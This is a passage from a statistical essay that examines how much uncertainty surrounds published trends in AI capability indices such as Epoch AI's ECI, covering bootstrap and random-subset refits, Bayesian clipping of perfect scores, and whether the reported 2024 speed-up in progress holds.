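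The usual standard error of a line fitted through the models' average scores is also about 0.10, because the scatter around that line comes from the same two rows. The interval of 0.45 to 0.67 that Ho and colleagues give for frontier progress probably comes from the standard error of a fitted line. If so, it reflects how much the estimate might change with other releases, but not with other benchmarks. In this invented example, such an interval would be half as wide as it should be. With 38 benchmarks instead of six, the benchmark row would shrink to 0.0053, less than the model row, and the fitted line's standard error would leave out much less of the uncertainty.

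The formula also shows how much new data would reduce the standard error. Doubling the number of models to 24 within the same three years lowers the standard error only from 0.21 to 0.20, while doubling the benchmarks to 12 lowers it to 0.16. Spreading the original 12 models over six years instead of three makes S four times as large but lowers the standard error only to 0.19, because the variation between benchmarks is unchanged.

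### Resampling rows and columns together

To include all three rows of the table, an analyst might resample the models and the benchmarks at the same time. Drawing individual scores from a single pool would badly understate the uncertainty. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, studied this problem with film ratings from Netflix, where each rating belongs to one film and one customer. Ratings of the same film resemble each other, so 1,000 ratings of one film contain much less information about films in general than one rating each of 1,000 films. Drawing from a pool ignores this resemblance. In the Netflix data, it understates the films' contribution to the variance of an average rating by a factor of about 56,200 and the customers' contribution by a factor of about 646.

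Each factor is the average number of ratings that share a film, or a customer, with a given rating. The table in *A Rosetta Stone* has 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so the corresponding factors are at least 35 for benchmarks and at least 7 for models. Resampling individual scores would therefore make the benchmark part of the standard error of an average score about six times too small.

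Owen's alternative is to draw the rows and columns separately and keep the cells where they cross. The statistician Peter McCullagh had examined this method for complete tables in 2000. An analyst draws 179 models with replacement and 38 benchmarks with replacement, then builds a new table from the scores of the drawn models on the drawn benchmarks. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) uses the method for experiments in which people respond to words. In its example, a draw contains one participant twice and one word three times, so that participant's result for that word appears six times.

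McCullagh had also proved that no resampling method of this general kind can give exactly the right variance, even for a simple average of a complete table. Drawing rows and columns separately makes the estimate too large, because it counts the cell-by-cell variation about three times. To see why, think of each draw as giving every model a random weight W and every benchmark a random weight V, each with an average of 1 and a variance of about 1. A cell gets the weight W × V, and

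W × V − 1 = (W − 1) + (V − 1) + (W − 1)(V − 1)

A cell's weight varies with the draw of models, the draw of benchmarks, and the combination of the two. Each part has a variance of about 1, so the weight's total variance is about 3. The contributions of whole models and whole benchmarks are almost right, since each depends mainly on one set of weights.

In the example, the overcount raises 0.0025 to 0.0075 and the standard error from 0.21 to 0.22. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2012) shows that with two factors the estimated variance is at most about three times the true value, and gets that high only where variation in single cells dominates. With three crossed factors, such as models, benchmarks and prompts, the multiple for that variation rises from three to seven. Owen mentions correcting the estimate by subtracting twice the variance given by the pooled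 shortcut, but the result can be negative, and he suggests that accepting a slightly wide interval may be better.

Having few benchmarks causes an error in the other direction. The bootstrap treats the benchmarks in hand as the whole population, so its variance is only (B − 1)/B times what it should be. For the six slopes, it gives a standard error of 0.167, where the jackknife gave 0.183. In the 12-model example, this shortfall lowers the variance by 0.0056 and the overcount raises it by 0.0050, so they nearly cancel. This is a coincidence, and an analyst with few benchmarks should correct for the shortfall.

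These results concern averages, but Owen expects a method that works for averages to work for smooth functions of them too. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves this for large samples. The slope of a line through a fixed set of models is a smooth function of averages, but the slope of a frontier is not, because the set of models on it changes abruptly.

### Draws that lose benchmarks or count them twice

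Six benchmarks are too few for a trustworthy interval, whatever the method. In the six-slope example, the outlying benchmark F has a slope of 1.6, and the others average 0.52. F is absent from about a third of the resamples, (5/6)⁶, appears once in 40% and twice in 20%. The resampled averages therefore cluster near 0.52, 0.70 and 0.88, with a few higher ones.

The middle 95% of these averages runs from 0.48 to 1.07, whereas the jackknife interval ran from 0.23 to 1.17. The bootstrap interval is narrower partly because it doesn't account for how poorly six values determine a spread. It also can't go below 0.4, the smallest slope in the set. Plotting the draws shows the clumps, which a standard error alone wouldn't show.

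In a stitched index, omitting a benchmark can also remove a link between groups of models. Suppose again that only two of 38 benchmarks connect the models of 2023 with those of 2025. Leave-one-benchmark-out never removes both, but a bootstrap over benchmarks omits both in 13% of its draws, and the slopes from those draws are artefacts. Discarding these draws without reporting it would make the estimate look more certain than it is.

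Resampling models as well as benchmarks leaves even fewer of the original scores in the table. A two-way draw from the table in *A Rosetta Stone* keeps, on average, about 530 of the 1,324 scores, some in several copies. A model with scores on exactly four benchmarks keeps all four in only 16% of the draws, so it will be missing from most of the results if the coverage rule counts different benchmarks. If the rule counts copies, a model can qualify on two benchmarks that were each drawn twice.

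A benchmark drawn twice gets double weight in the fit by design, but this can widen existing differences in weight. At an ECI near 145, one ARC-AGI score already counts about seven times as much as a WeirdML score under the noise levels assumed earlier. In a draw with ARC-AGI twice and WeirdML once, it counts about 14 times as much. A Bayesian fit would also treat the copy as independent evidence and give narrower intervals for models with scores on that benchmark, so the analyst should use the spread across draws and ignore the intervals within each one.

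Random weights avoid some of these problems. Owen and Eckles prefer to multiply the data by independent random weights with an average of 1 and a variance of 1, mainly because this is easier to compute on very large data sets. Weights from an exponential distribution meet both conditions and are never exactly zero. Every benchmark stays in the table with a larger or smaller weight, so no link disappears completely and the same models pass the coverage rule each time. If the weights are instead 0 or 2 with equal chance, the method amounts to using a random half of the benchmarks, which is close to the random-subset check.

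### Why the frontier and its models resist resampling

A frontier is a running maximum, and a resample contains only models from the original table, so resampling models can lower the frontier but never raise it. Any given model is missing from about 37% of resamples, and when a missing model held the record, a weaker one takes its place.

Resampling models changes the trend slope if it lowers the frontier more at some dates than at others. The drop is larger when the best models are further apart. If the models available at some date are evenly spaced, g points apart, the resampled frontier is about 0.58 × g too low on average. Suppose the best models were three points apart at the start of a three-year period and one point apart at the end, because more developers were competing. The frontier would then be 1.7 points too low at the start and 0.6 too low at the end, which adds about 0.4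 points a year to the slope. The resampled slopes would be centred on a value that is too high, and a reader could not detect this bias from their spread.

Errors in the scores have the opposite effect. If two models are equally capable and each score has a standard error of two points, the higher score will be 1.1 points too high on average. Refitting on resampled benchmarks adds new errors of this kind before the frontier is selected.

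The records are often close enough for this to matter. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 and OpenAI's o3, released 16 days later, scored 147.1, but their 90% intervals overlap.

An analyst can instead fix the list of frontier models in advance and resample only those. This gives a smooth statistic but leaves out the uncertainty about which models belong on the list. Comparing the centre of each version's distribution with the original slope shows how much the running maximum distorts the result. The code also needs a rule for models drawn twice. A copy of a model doesn't beat the original, so a strict definition of the frontier would count the model once, but a bootstrap of a fitted line must count it twice.

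The ordinary bootstrap also treats every release as a separate piece of evidence, even when several come from the same developer. A developer's successive models may share training data, methods or even a base model, so if one is above the trend, the next probably is too. Four of the first five reasoning models on Epoch AI's frontier (o1-mini, o1, o3 and o3-pro) came from OpenAI.

In the 12-model example, if the models formed six neighbouring pairs and the two models in each pair shared the same u, the model row of the variance table would almost double, from 0.0085 to 0.0166, and the total standard error would rise from 0.21 to 0.23. A bootstrap over single models would miss this increase, but resampling whole model families would capture it if there were enough families. A constant advantage for one developer distorts a slope less, provided that the developer released models throughout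 the period rather than mostly at one end of it.

### How many benchmarks a suite is worth

Benchmarks can also provide overlapping evidence. Suppose they fall into equal groups of k, and their slopes have a correlation of ρ within groups and zero between groups. The variance from the choice of benchmarks is then 1 + (k − 1)ρ times s_β²/B. With 40 benchmarks in four groups of ten and ρ = 0.5, this factor is 5.5, so the suite gives about as much precision as seven independent benchmarks. An ordinary bootstrap over benchmarks would treat all 40 as independent.

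Published correlations between benchmarks measure how similarly two benchmarks rank models, so they are not estimates of ρ, which describes whether an unusually steep trend on one benchmark goes with an unusually steep trend on another. For example, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (The analysis section of the same page gives the last two figures the other way round and counts 15 benchmarks.)

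The range of model release dates also affects correlations between benchmarks. Epoch AI points out that METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test will rank models released so far apart in the same order. Two benchmarks can therefore have a high correlation because models improved on both, even if they improved at different rates. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other tests.

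An analyst could estimate ρ for slopes by computing each benchmark's slope separately for several periods and checking whether related benchmarks speed up and slow down together. But most benchmarks saturate too soon to provide more than one or two periods, so it is more practical to try several plausible values of ρ, or to resample groups of benchmarks, and report how much the band widens.

### What a Bayesian index includes

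In November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian model for estimating the ECI and its uncertainty. The method starts with a broad range of possible values for each unknown, called a prior, and uses the scores to narrow it to a posterior, a probability distribution over the values that remain plausible. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch made the change to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly.

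Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes the earlier least-squares fit, which Epoch AI still uses for its separate mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity scores. To get intervals for the mathematics and software scores, Epoch AI takes about 1,000 draws of the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the main index. For each draw, it resamples each model's benchmark results ten times and refits the model's capability. The intervals for the main index before November probably came from a similar bootstrap.

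Resampling benchmarks separately for each model is a good way to check how precisely a few scores estimate one model's capability, but it is much less suitable for a trend. A draw may leave out a benchmark for one model and keep it for the next, so the effect of a benchmark with an unusually steep trend largely averages out over the models. In the example with six benchmarks and 12 models, this method would give a standard error of about 0.09 for the slope, less than half of the 0.19 from resampling whole benchmarks.

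Epoch AI scales all the domain scores to rise at the same overall pace as the main index, so comparing them doesn't show how the choice of benchmarks affects the rate of progress. Epoch AI warns that the scores can't show long-term differences in growth between domains.

The new posterior is a joint distribution over each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, slope and noise level. Epoch AI gives capability and difficulty wide, flat priors, and estimates from the data how much slopes and noise levels vary between benchmarks. It reports the mean of each model's capability distribution and a 90% interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If a model's score depends on a benchmark whose difficulty is poorly known, the model's interval now includes that uncertainty.

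The posterior describes what is plausible given the scores in the table, so it does not account for the choice of benchmarks. The statistical model has no term for benchmarks on which progress is faster or slower than the index implies. If recent models consistently did better on mathematics tests than the fitted curves predict, the fit would treat each result as independent noise. An analyst can take one set of capabilities from each posterior draw and fit a line to each set, but the spread of those slopes would mostly reflect errors in measuring the models. Those errors correspond to the last row of the variance table, the smallest of the three, plus some of the first row wrongly counted as noise. The spread includes the scatter of the models around the trend only if the analyst also adds the uncertainty of each fitted line.

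One way to account for the choice of benchmarks in the uncertainty estimate is to repeat the whole Bayesian fit on resampled sets of benchmarks. This takes more computation than repeating a least-squares fit, because each run of Epoch AI's main fit uses four chains (independent sequences of random draws) with at least 1,000 draws each.

Another way is to use a hierarchical model, which gives every benchmark its own rate of progress and estimates how much these rates vary (s_β in the formula). *HiBayES*, by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, provides a general framework of this type for AI evaluations, including those with fewer than 20 data points. Such a model could yield a prediction for a benchmark that nobody has built yet, but only by assuming that the new benchmark resembles the existing ones. The objection that the benchmarks are not a random sample applies to that prediction as much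 as to a bootstrap.

### Perfect scores and rival solutions

The Bayesian method also adds assumptions. The new ECI models the scatter of scores with a beta distribution, which covers only values strictly between 0 and 1. Epoch AI therefore clips the scores before the fit, changing 0% to 0.1% and 100% to 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice.

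The formula for the beta distribution shows how that can happen. If a model gets every question right on a benchmark with a typical scatter of five percentage points, its expected score might be 99%, or it might be 95% and the model was lucky. Clipping the perfect score to 99.99% instead of 99.9% raises the odds in favour of 99% by a factor of about 9,000. On ARC-AGI, these two expected scores are about eight ECI points apart. The model's other scores and the benchmark's estimated noise will limit the effect, but the choice between 99.9% and 99.99% is arbitrary, and a 200-question test is too short to distinguish them. Under the earlier least-squares method, the same change would have made almost no difference.

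A score near a benchmark's ceiling should provide little information about a model's capability. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a deliberately simple statistical model to estimate that a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would locate an AI model to within 0.75 ECI points, while a score of 95% would locate it only to within four.

Perfect scores are most likely to come from recent models on older tests, so clipping them could affect the end of a trend, where the slope is most sensitive. Bootstrapping over benchmarks or models would not reveal this, because every draw uses the same clipping rule. The analyst has to repeat the fit with several clipping limits, or treat each clipped score as known only to be above, say, 99.5%.

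More flexible versions of the index can fail to produce a single answer. In September 2026, an extension of the ECI estimated four abilities for each model instead of one and placed groups of people on the same scales. Only 6% of the cells in its table had scores, and without further assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. It helped to assume that human experts are at least as good as skilled non-experts on every ability, and to favour estimates in which each new release in a model family improves on the one before, by more when the releases are further apart in time.

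Even so, four of the ten runs reached a second solution that fitted the scores equally well. It gave different estimates of the ability to carry out long tasks for the groups of people and for 18 older or smaller models. The results for frontier models stayed the same, but some of the dates when AI was expected to overtake people moved by months or years.

An interval computed within either solution would exclude the other. Epoch AI accepts a fit only if its four chains agree closely, which would usually expose such a split. But if each chain had a 60% chance of reaching the first solution and a 40% chance of reaching the second, all four would reach the same one about 16% of the time, and the fit would pass the check.

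The assumption about new releases also affects measured trends, because it builds some improvement into the estimates before the scores are considered, especially for models with few scores. The one-number index of Ho and colleagues and the current ECI make no assumption about how capability changes over time, so a rising trend in either has to come from the scores.

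## Refitting on random subsets of the benchmarks

In a random-subset check, the analyst removes a share of the benchmarks at random, repeats the whole analysis on the rest and records the trend slope. The analyst does this repeatedly, usually a hundred times or more, drawing each subset from the full table. Trying every subset is impractical, since there are about 35 billion ways to keep 19 benchmarks out of 38. Unlike a bootstrap, the check never counts a benchmark twice in the same refit, so each refit uses an ordinary but smaller table.

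Each round has to re-estimate the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes as well as the models' capabilities. Refitting only the capabilities, as Epoch AI does for its mathematics and software scores, would keep the difficulties and slopes estimated from the full table, so the removed benchmarks would still influence every trend slope.

### From the spread to a standard error

The width of the middle 95% of the resulting slopes depends on the share of benchmarks the analyst keeps, so this range is not a confidence interval. If the analyst kept 37 of 38, all the slopes would be nearly the same, even if the benchmarks disagreed strongly.

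For an average of n separate slopes, there is an exact correction. Let f be the share kept and s² the variance of the slopes. The average of a random subset varies around the full average with a variance of s²(1 − f)/(fn). The term 1 − f reflects the overlap between the subset and the full set, and at f = 1 no variation remains. The squared standard error of the full average is s²/n. Dividing this by the subset variance gives f/(1 − f), so

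standard error = standard deviation across subsets × √(f/(1 − f))

If each subset keeps half the benchmarks, the correction factor is 1 and the spread needs no adjustment. If each keeps 80%, the factor is 2, so the raw spread is half of the uncertainty. At 90%, the factor is 3 and the raw spread is a third of the uncertainty.

The six slopes from the earlier example (0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 1.6) confirm the formula.

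| Benchmarks kept | Standard deviation across all subsets | Factor | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 6 | 0.08 | 2.24 | 0.18 |
| 4 of 6 | 0.13 | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| 3 of 6 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 2 of 6 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

The standard error is right in every row, but the shape of the distribution can still be misleading. Of the 20 subsets of three benchmarks, the ten without benchmark F have averages between 0.47 and 0.57, and the ten with it have averages between 0.83 and 0.93, so none is close to the full average of 0.70.

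Statisticians call this calculation the delete-d jackknife, where d is the number of benchmarks removed. The leave-one-out jackknife is the case d = 1. Removing more benchmarks at a time helps with estimates that change abruptly. For a median, the leave-one-out version gives a wrong standard error even in very large samples, while the delete-d version works if d is large compared with √n, where n is the total number of benchmarks. With 38 benchmarks, √n is about six. Frontier membership also changes abruptly, so removing ten or more benchmarks is probably safer than removing one. The related theory of subsampling covers a much wider range of estimates, but it requires subsets that are large and yet a small part of the full set, and 38 benchmarks are too few to meet both conditions.

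### Why the factor is only approximate for a stitched index

The correction assumes that a fit to half the benchmarks behaves like the full fit with more noise. In a stitched index, the smaller table also loses models and links. The models in Ho and colleagues' data have an average of 7.4 scores each, so using half the benchmarks would leave an average of 3.7, below the four that their coverage rule requires. A model with exactly four scores keeps them all in only 5% of half-size subsets, and in 37% of subsets that keep 30 of the 38 benchmarks. If only two benchmarks link the oldest models to the newest, both are missing from 24% of the half-size subsets and 4% of the 30-benchmark subsets. These losses add variation that the full table doesn't have, so the corrected standard error will probably be too large.

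Dropping the anchor benchmark changes the unit, but keeping it in every subset means the subsets are no longer fully random. The anchor hardly mattered for Ho and colleagues, but it can matter more in other indices. For the capability scale in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), the median agreement between model rankings across pairs of anchors was only 0.81, and the pairs with weak agreement all combined GSM8K with an older knowledge test. One remedy is to divide each trend slope by the range of capabilities in the same fit, which cancels the unit. Ho and colleagues recorded that range for every subset but report numbers only for the slope.

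An analyst can test the correction by running the check at several values of f, such as 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8. If the correction works, the corrected standard errors will agree, as they do in the six-slope table. A much larger corrected standard error at f = 0.5 would suggest that the half-size tables are too sparse to use.

### The published band for frontier progress

Ho and colleagues checked their main estimate of 0.55 units a year by refitting on 100 random selections of benchmarks. The median slope was 0.54, and 95% of the slopes lay between 0.43 and 0.64. Under their conversion from capability to time horizon, a slope of 0.43 means the horizon doubles every 5.2 months, and a slope of 0.64 means it doubles every 3.5 months.

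The authors call the range a 95% confidence interval. That would be about right if they kept half the benchmarks, but the paper says only that they dropped "some fraction". Readers who find the fraction in the published code can use the matching row of the table below. The third column gives 0.55 plus or minus two corrected standard errors. The last column also includes the scatter of frontier models around the line, assuming that the paper's main interval of 0.45 to 0.67 measures that scatter.

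| Share of benchmarks kept | Factor | Band for the choice of benchmarks | Band with the scatter of models added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.44 to 0.66 | 0.40 to 0.70 |
| 67% | 1.41 | 0.40 to 0.70 | 0.36 to 0.74 |
| 80% | 2 | 0.34 to 0.76 | 0.31 to 0.79 |
| 90% | 3 | 0.23 to 0.87 | 0.21 to 0.89 |

Two or three of the 100 refits determine each end of the published range, so each end is uncertain by about 0.014 units before any rescaling. The ranges in the last column are also slightly too wide, because both of their sources include the models' strengths and luck on single benchmarks.

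The close match between 0.54 and 0.55 is weaker evidence than it may seem. For a plain average, estimates from random subsets centre on the full estimate whatever the data. In the six-slope example, the subset averages have a mean of exactly 0.70 at every value of f, even though five of the six slopes are below that. For a stitched index, the match does show that removing benchmarks at random doesn't systematically raise or lower the slope, which might have happened because of weak links or a different frontier.

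The evidence for rapid growth is still good. Even if Ho and colleagues dropped only a tenth of the benchmarks each time, the corrected band stays well above zero. But the second decimal place in 0.55 has little support, and the paper's summary on Epoch AI's website sensibly rounds the rate to "about 0.6 units per year". The choice of period also matters. Including data from before 2023 gives a slope of 0.42, just below the range that contains 95% of the slopes from the random subsets.

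Refitting on random subsets can't test whether growth was steady, because every refit uses a single straight line. Suppose a frontier rises by 0.35 units a year in the first half of a period and by 0.75 in the second. With evenly spaced releases, the fitted line has a slope of 0.55, the same as for constant growth at that rate. If all the benchmarks reflected the same change of pace, every random subset would also give about 0.55. To test steadiness, the analyst would have to fit two lines in each round and record the ratio of their slopes.

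Other evidence counts against a constant rate. Ho and colleagues estimate that the slope almost doubled in spring 2024, and Epoch AI found in 2026 that separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted later ECI scores better than a single line. The 0.55 figure is therefore best read as an average over 2023 to 2025 and is a poor guide to the pace at either end of that period.

### Benchmarks that developers report

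Random subsets can also help show whether a deliberate split of the benchmarks makes an unusually large difference. Ho and colleagues tested for tuning by comparing the benchmarks that developers report with the others. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, with p-values of 0.10 to 0.37 when compared with random splits. The paper describes this difference as a sixth of a year's progress, but at 0.55 units a year it is slightly more than a fifth.

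The two sets have no benchmark in common, so separate fits would produce two unrelated scales. Ho and colleagues therefore included one benchmark in both fits as an anchor and repeated the comparison with each benchmark in turn. The p-values averaged 0.22. These tests are not independent, because they all reuse the same scores.

A p-value of 0.22 is weak evidence both for and against tuning. If the differences from random divisions follow a bell curve and the test counts both directions, their standard deviation is about 0.10 units. The test would then detect a true difference of 0.12 units at the usual 5% threshold only about one time in four. For an 80% chance of detection, the true difference would have to be about 0.27 units, or half a year of progress. The data are compatible with anything from no tuning to an advantage of 0.31 units, which is almost seven months. If the test counted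 only one direction, it was even less likely to detect a true difference.

The labels add further uncertainty because developers may report a test without tuning for it, or tune for a test they never report. Both would shrink the measured difference. The sets also differ in content, since seven of the nine reported benchmarks test mathematics, programming, cybersecurity or computer use, while the candidates for the other set include video games, story writing and visual physics. A significant result could therefore have meant that models really were better at mathematics and programming.

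An average over all models could also hide benchmark tuning by some developers. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. This would mainly distort the measured gap between open and proprietary models, and would affect the frontier trend less if most frontier models are proprietary.

A real difference of 0.12 would affect the rate of progress only if the advantage changed over time. Suppose it grew from zero to 0.24 units over two and a half years, averaging 0.12. The reported benchmarks would then rise about 0.1 units a year faster than the others. An index that gave both sets equal weight would overstate progress by about 0.05 units a year, or roughly a tenth of the published rate.

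### Biases that every subset shares

Refitting on random subsets, like bootstrapping, can't reveal a bias that all the benchmarks share, and it is little better at revealing one that affects most of them. If 30 of the 38 benchmarks overstated yearly progress by 0.2 units, the average slope would be 0.16 too high, but this bias would add a standard deviation of only 0.013 to the slopes from random halves. Even the least affected half would contain 11 biased benchmarks, and its slope would be 0.12 too high.

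Such a bias is plausible. Ho and colleagues say that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI points out that developers have targeted mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. This suits reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for correct answers. Progress may have been slower on work that is harder to check, and if a table contains little of that work, a random half of it will too.

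Close agreement between subsets does not rule out a shared emphasis on tasks that developers train for. The 12 benchmarks that Zhu studied have an average rank correlation of 0.79 with each other, so the averages of two random halves would correlate at about 0.96, whether the benchmarks had general capability or that emphasis in common. Agreement between indices has the same weakness. The capability scale in *The Price of Intelligence* has a correlation of 0.93 with Epoch AI's index across 504 models, but the paper concedes that almost any competent measure would pass such a check.

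Benchmark design could introduce a different shared bias. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that designers aim for tests that separate current and near-future models. If each new test covered a narrower range of true ability than the last, an index might rise in a straight line while progress slowed. The formula behind the index can distinguish this from steady progress only by assuming that scores follow the same S-shaped curve on every benchmark, apart from a shift and a stretch, and every refit on a random subset makes the same assumption.

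Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about as well as the S-curve, explaining 86.8% of the variation compared with 86.4%, so the scores are little help in choosing between them. Yet on the S-curve, a gain from 88% to 95% represents 3.4 times as much capability as a gain from 50% to 57%, while on the straight line the two gains are equal. According to the essay, the choice between common curves is a fairly minor problem because the broad picture stays the same, and the assumption that one shape fits every benchmark is more of a danger. An analyst can at least re-estimate the trend with several curves, a check that refitting on random subsets can't replace.

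To check for a bias in the tests themselves, the analyst needs evidence from outside the table. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists one such test from November 2026, in which six models were given real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met Epoch AI's standard for employees. One round measures only a level of performance, but repeating the test with successive models would give a rate of progress to compare with the index.

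## Does the reported 2024 speed-up in capability indices hold?

The claim that AI progress sped up in 2024 has appeared in three main versions, all based on scores that Epoch AI collects. Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the capabilities of frontier models and estimated the date of the bend from the data, which gave April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95.

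Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applied the idea to the ECI, with data going back to December 2021. Epoch AI summarised the result as a gain of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. In September 2026, it divided the data by type of model instead of by date. It fitted one line to record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and another to record-setting non-reasoning models.

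| Analysis | Data begin | Division | Earlier rate | Later rate | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, main fit | 2023 | April 2024, chosen by the fit | 0.352 units | 0.689 units | 1.95 |
| Ho and colleagues, longer period | 2019 | Mid-2024, chosen by the fit | – | – | 1.7 |
| Epoch AI, extended ECI | December 2021 | April 2024 | 8 points | 15 points | 1.9 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | March 2023 | Type of model | 6 points | 14 points | 2.2 |

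The last ratio uses unrounded slopes. The analyses share most of their models and benchmarks, so their agreement is little evidence that a different set of benchmarks would show the same speed-up.

The early data are also limited. A rate of 8 points a year from December 2021 to April 2024 adds up to about 19 points, but in the scores Epoch AI published with that estimate, the interval for GLaM, a Google model from December 2021, is 27 points wide. Epoch AI advises caution with ECI estimates from before 2023.

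The September 2026 version also allows for a sudden jump, because it fits two separate lines instead of a single line with a bend. On 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the other line is at 132.6. The jump of 4.7 points equals almost nine months of progress at the earlier rate. A single line with a bend can only show such a jump as a steeper slope, so part of the speed-up in the first two versions may be a one-off gain.

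### Break dates chosen from the data

An analyst who searches for the best break date will find one even in a steady trend. Some runs of models will lie above or below the trend line by chance, and the best-fitting break will fall where this scatter looks most like a change of pace. If ten candidate dates each had an independent 5% chance of showing a spurious change, at least one would do so 40% of the time. Neighbouring dates share most of their models, so the real chance of a false break is lower, but the search still makes speed-ups and slowdowns look larger than they are.

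A change of slope is hard to measure even when the analyst fixes its date in advance. If releases are evenly spaced and the break falls in the middle, the standard error of the difference between the two slopes is four times that of the slope of a single line through all the data. Ho and colleagues' interval of 0.45 to 0.67 for the single slope implies a standard error of about 0.055, if the interval comes from the fitted line. The standard error of the difference would then be about 0.22, and the estimated difference of 0.34 is only about 1.5 times that. The true ratio is probably slightly higher, because a real bend would add to the scatter around a single line and so inflate the standard error.

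Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which capabilities rose steadily. They gave each simulated model scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks and ran the full procedure, including the search for a break. They counted a speed-up as detected when the slope ratio exceeded a threshold, such as 2. On average, the method detected a speed-up in 38% of the simulations where there was none. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the amount of data.

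With a false-positive rate of 38%, a detection is weak evidence. Even if the method caught every real speed-up, a detection would multiply the odds that one occurred by only 1/0.38, or 2.6. The factor would be 7 at the lowest false-positive rate, 14%, and 1.9 at the highest. The historical data do not quite count as a detection under the paper's rule, since 1.95 is below the threshold of 2.

The simulations were designed around noticing a new speed-up within months of its start, whereas the historical data cover about a year and a half after April 2024. A longer record should produce fewer false alarms. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend using it to flag possible speed-ups for further investigation.

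The false-positive rate also matters for interpreting the other simulation result. The method detected a true doubling of the pace within two to three months under moderate noise, but it detected a fourfold or eightfold increase hardly any sooner. Much larger changes should be detected much faster, so some of the early detections may have been false alarms that happened to come at the right time.

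### How much depends on GPT-4

Splitting the data by model type avoids having to search for the date when the trend changed, but the result still depends on which models are included in the fit. Epoch AI publishes the scores behind its September 2026 trend lines, 13 for reasoning models and 10 for the others, so readers can refit the lines with some models left out.

The reasoning line is stable. Removing any one of its 13 models leaves the slope between 13.8 and 14.6 points a year. The other line depends heavily on the March 2023 version of GPT-4, as the following refits show.

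| Change to the non-reasoning line | Slope, points a year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Remove any one model other than GPT-4 | 5.8 to 6.4 | 2.2 to 2.4 |
| Remove GPT-4 (March 2023) | 10.8 | 1.3 |
| Remove it and let later GPT-4 versions set the record | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| Put GPT-4 at the bottom of its 90% interval | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| Put GPT-4 at the top of its 90% interval | 4.7 | 3.0 |

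GPT-4 is the only 2023 model on this line. The next record, by Claude 3 Opus, came almost a year later and was only 0.3 points higher. Because GPT-4 is so much earlier than the other models, it contributes 58% of Σ(t − t̄)², the denominator of the slope formula, and its relatively high score flattens the line.

This isn't a reason to remove GPT-4, because the slow early rate is correct if the frontier really stood still for most of 2023. But Epoch AI rates the June 2023 version of GPT-4 more than four points below the March version, which gives an idea of how uncertain the starting level is. The ratio is above 1 in every row, so the data favour some speed-up, but the later rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third faster than the early rate to three times as fast.

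The refits also weaken the link between the speed-up and reasoning models. Non-reasoning models improved by 10.8 points a year from February 2024 to February 2025. Ho and colleagues estimated that the break came in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. Progress may have picked up in two steps, or GPT-4 may have been so far ahead of the trend that progress in the following year looks slow.

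### The April 2026 study

The most thorough published test is Epoch AI's April 2026 report, which compares types of curve by how well they predict scores not used in the fit. A flexible curve can closely fit noise in past scores, but this does not help it predict the scores of new models, so this method is much less likely to produce a false speed-up than a search for the best-fitting bend.

The study used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML. For each it compared eight curves. Three consist of straight lines:

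- one line for the whole period,
- separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models,
- a line with at most one break, included only if it improves the fit enough to justify the extra complexity.

The other five bend smoothly upwards. They range from a line with a slight logarithmic bend, through quadratic, power-law and exponential curves, to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI did not allow any of the five to bend downwards, so only the versions with two lines or a break could show a slowdown.

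For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted every curve to data up to June 2024 and predicted the later scores. It then added the next observation, refitted the curves and predicted again, repeating this until the end of the series. The starting points for the other measures were January 2024 for the time horizon, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each fit.

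Epoch AI repeated this with four ways of selecting the data, because more frequent releases can look like faster progress. The first used models that beat all earlier ones, and the second used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third recorded the best available score on each day, and the fourth drew a straight line between successive records. The last two use daily values, so splitting one advance into five small releases doesn't give that period five times the weight.

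The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of a speed-up under all four selections. Across these measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast after an initial jump. Several of the upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, so the study could not determine a precise growth rate. A single straight line predicted best for WeirdML.

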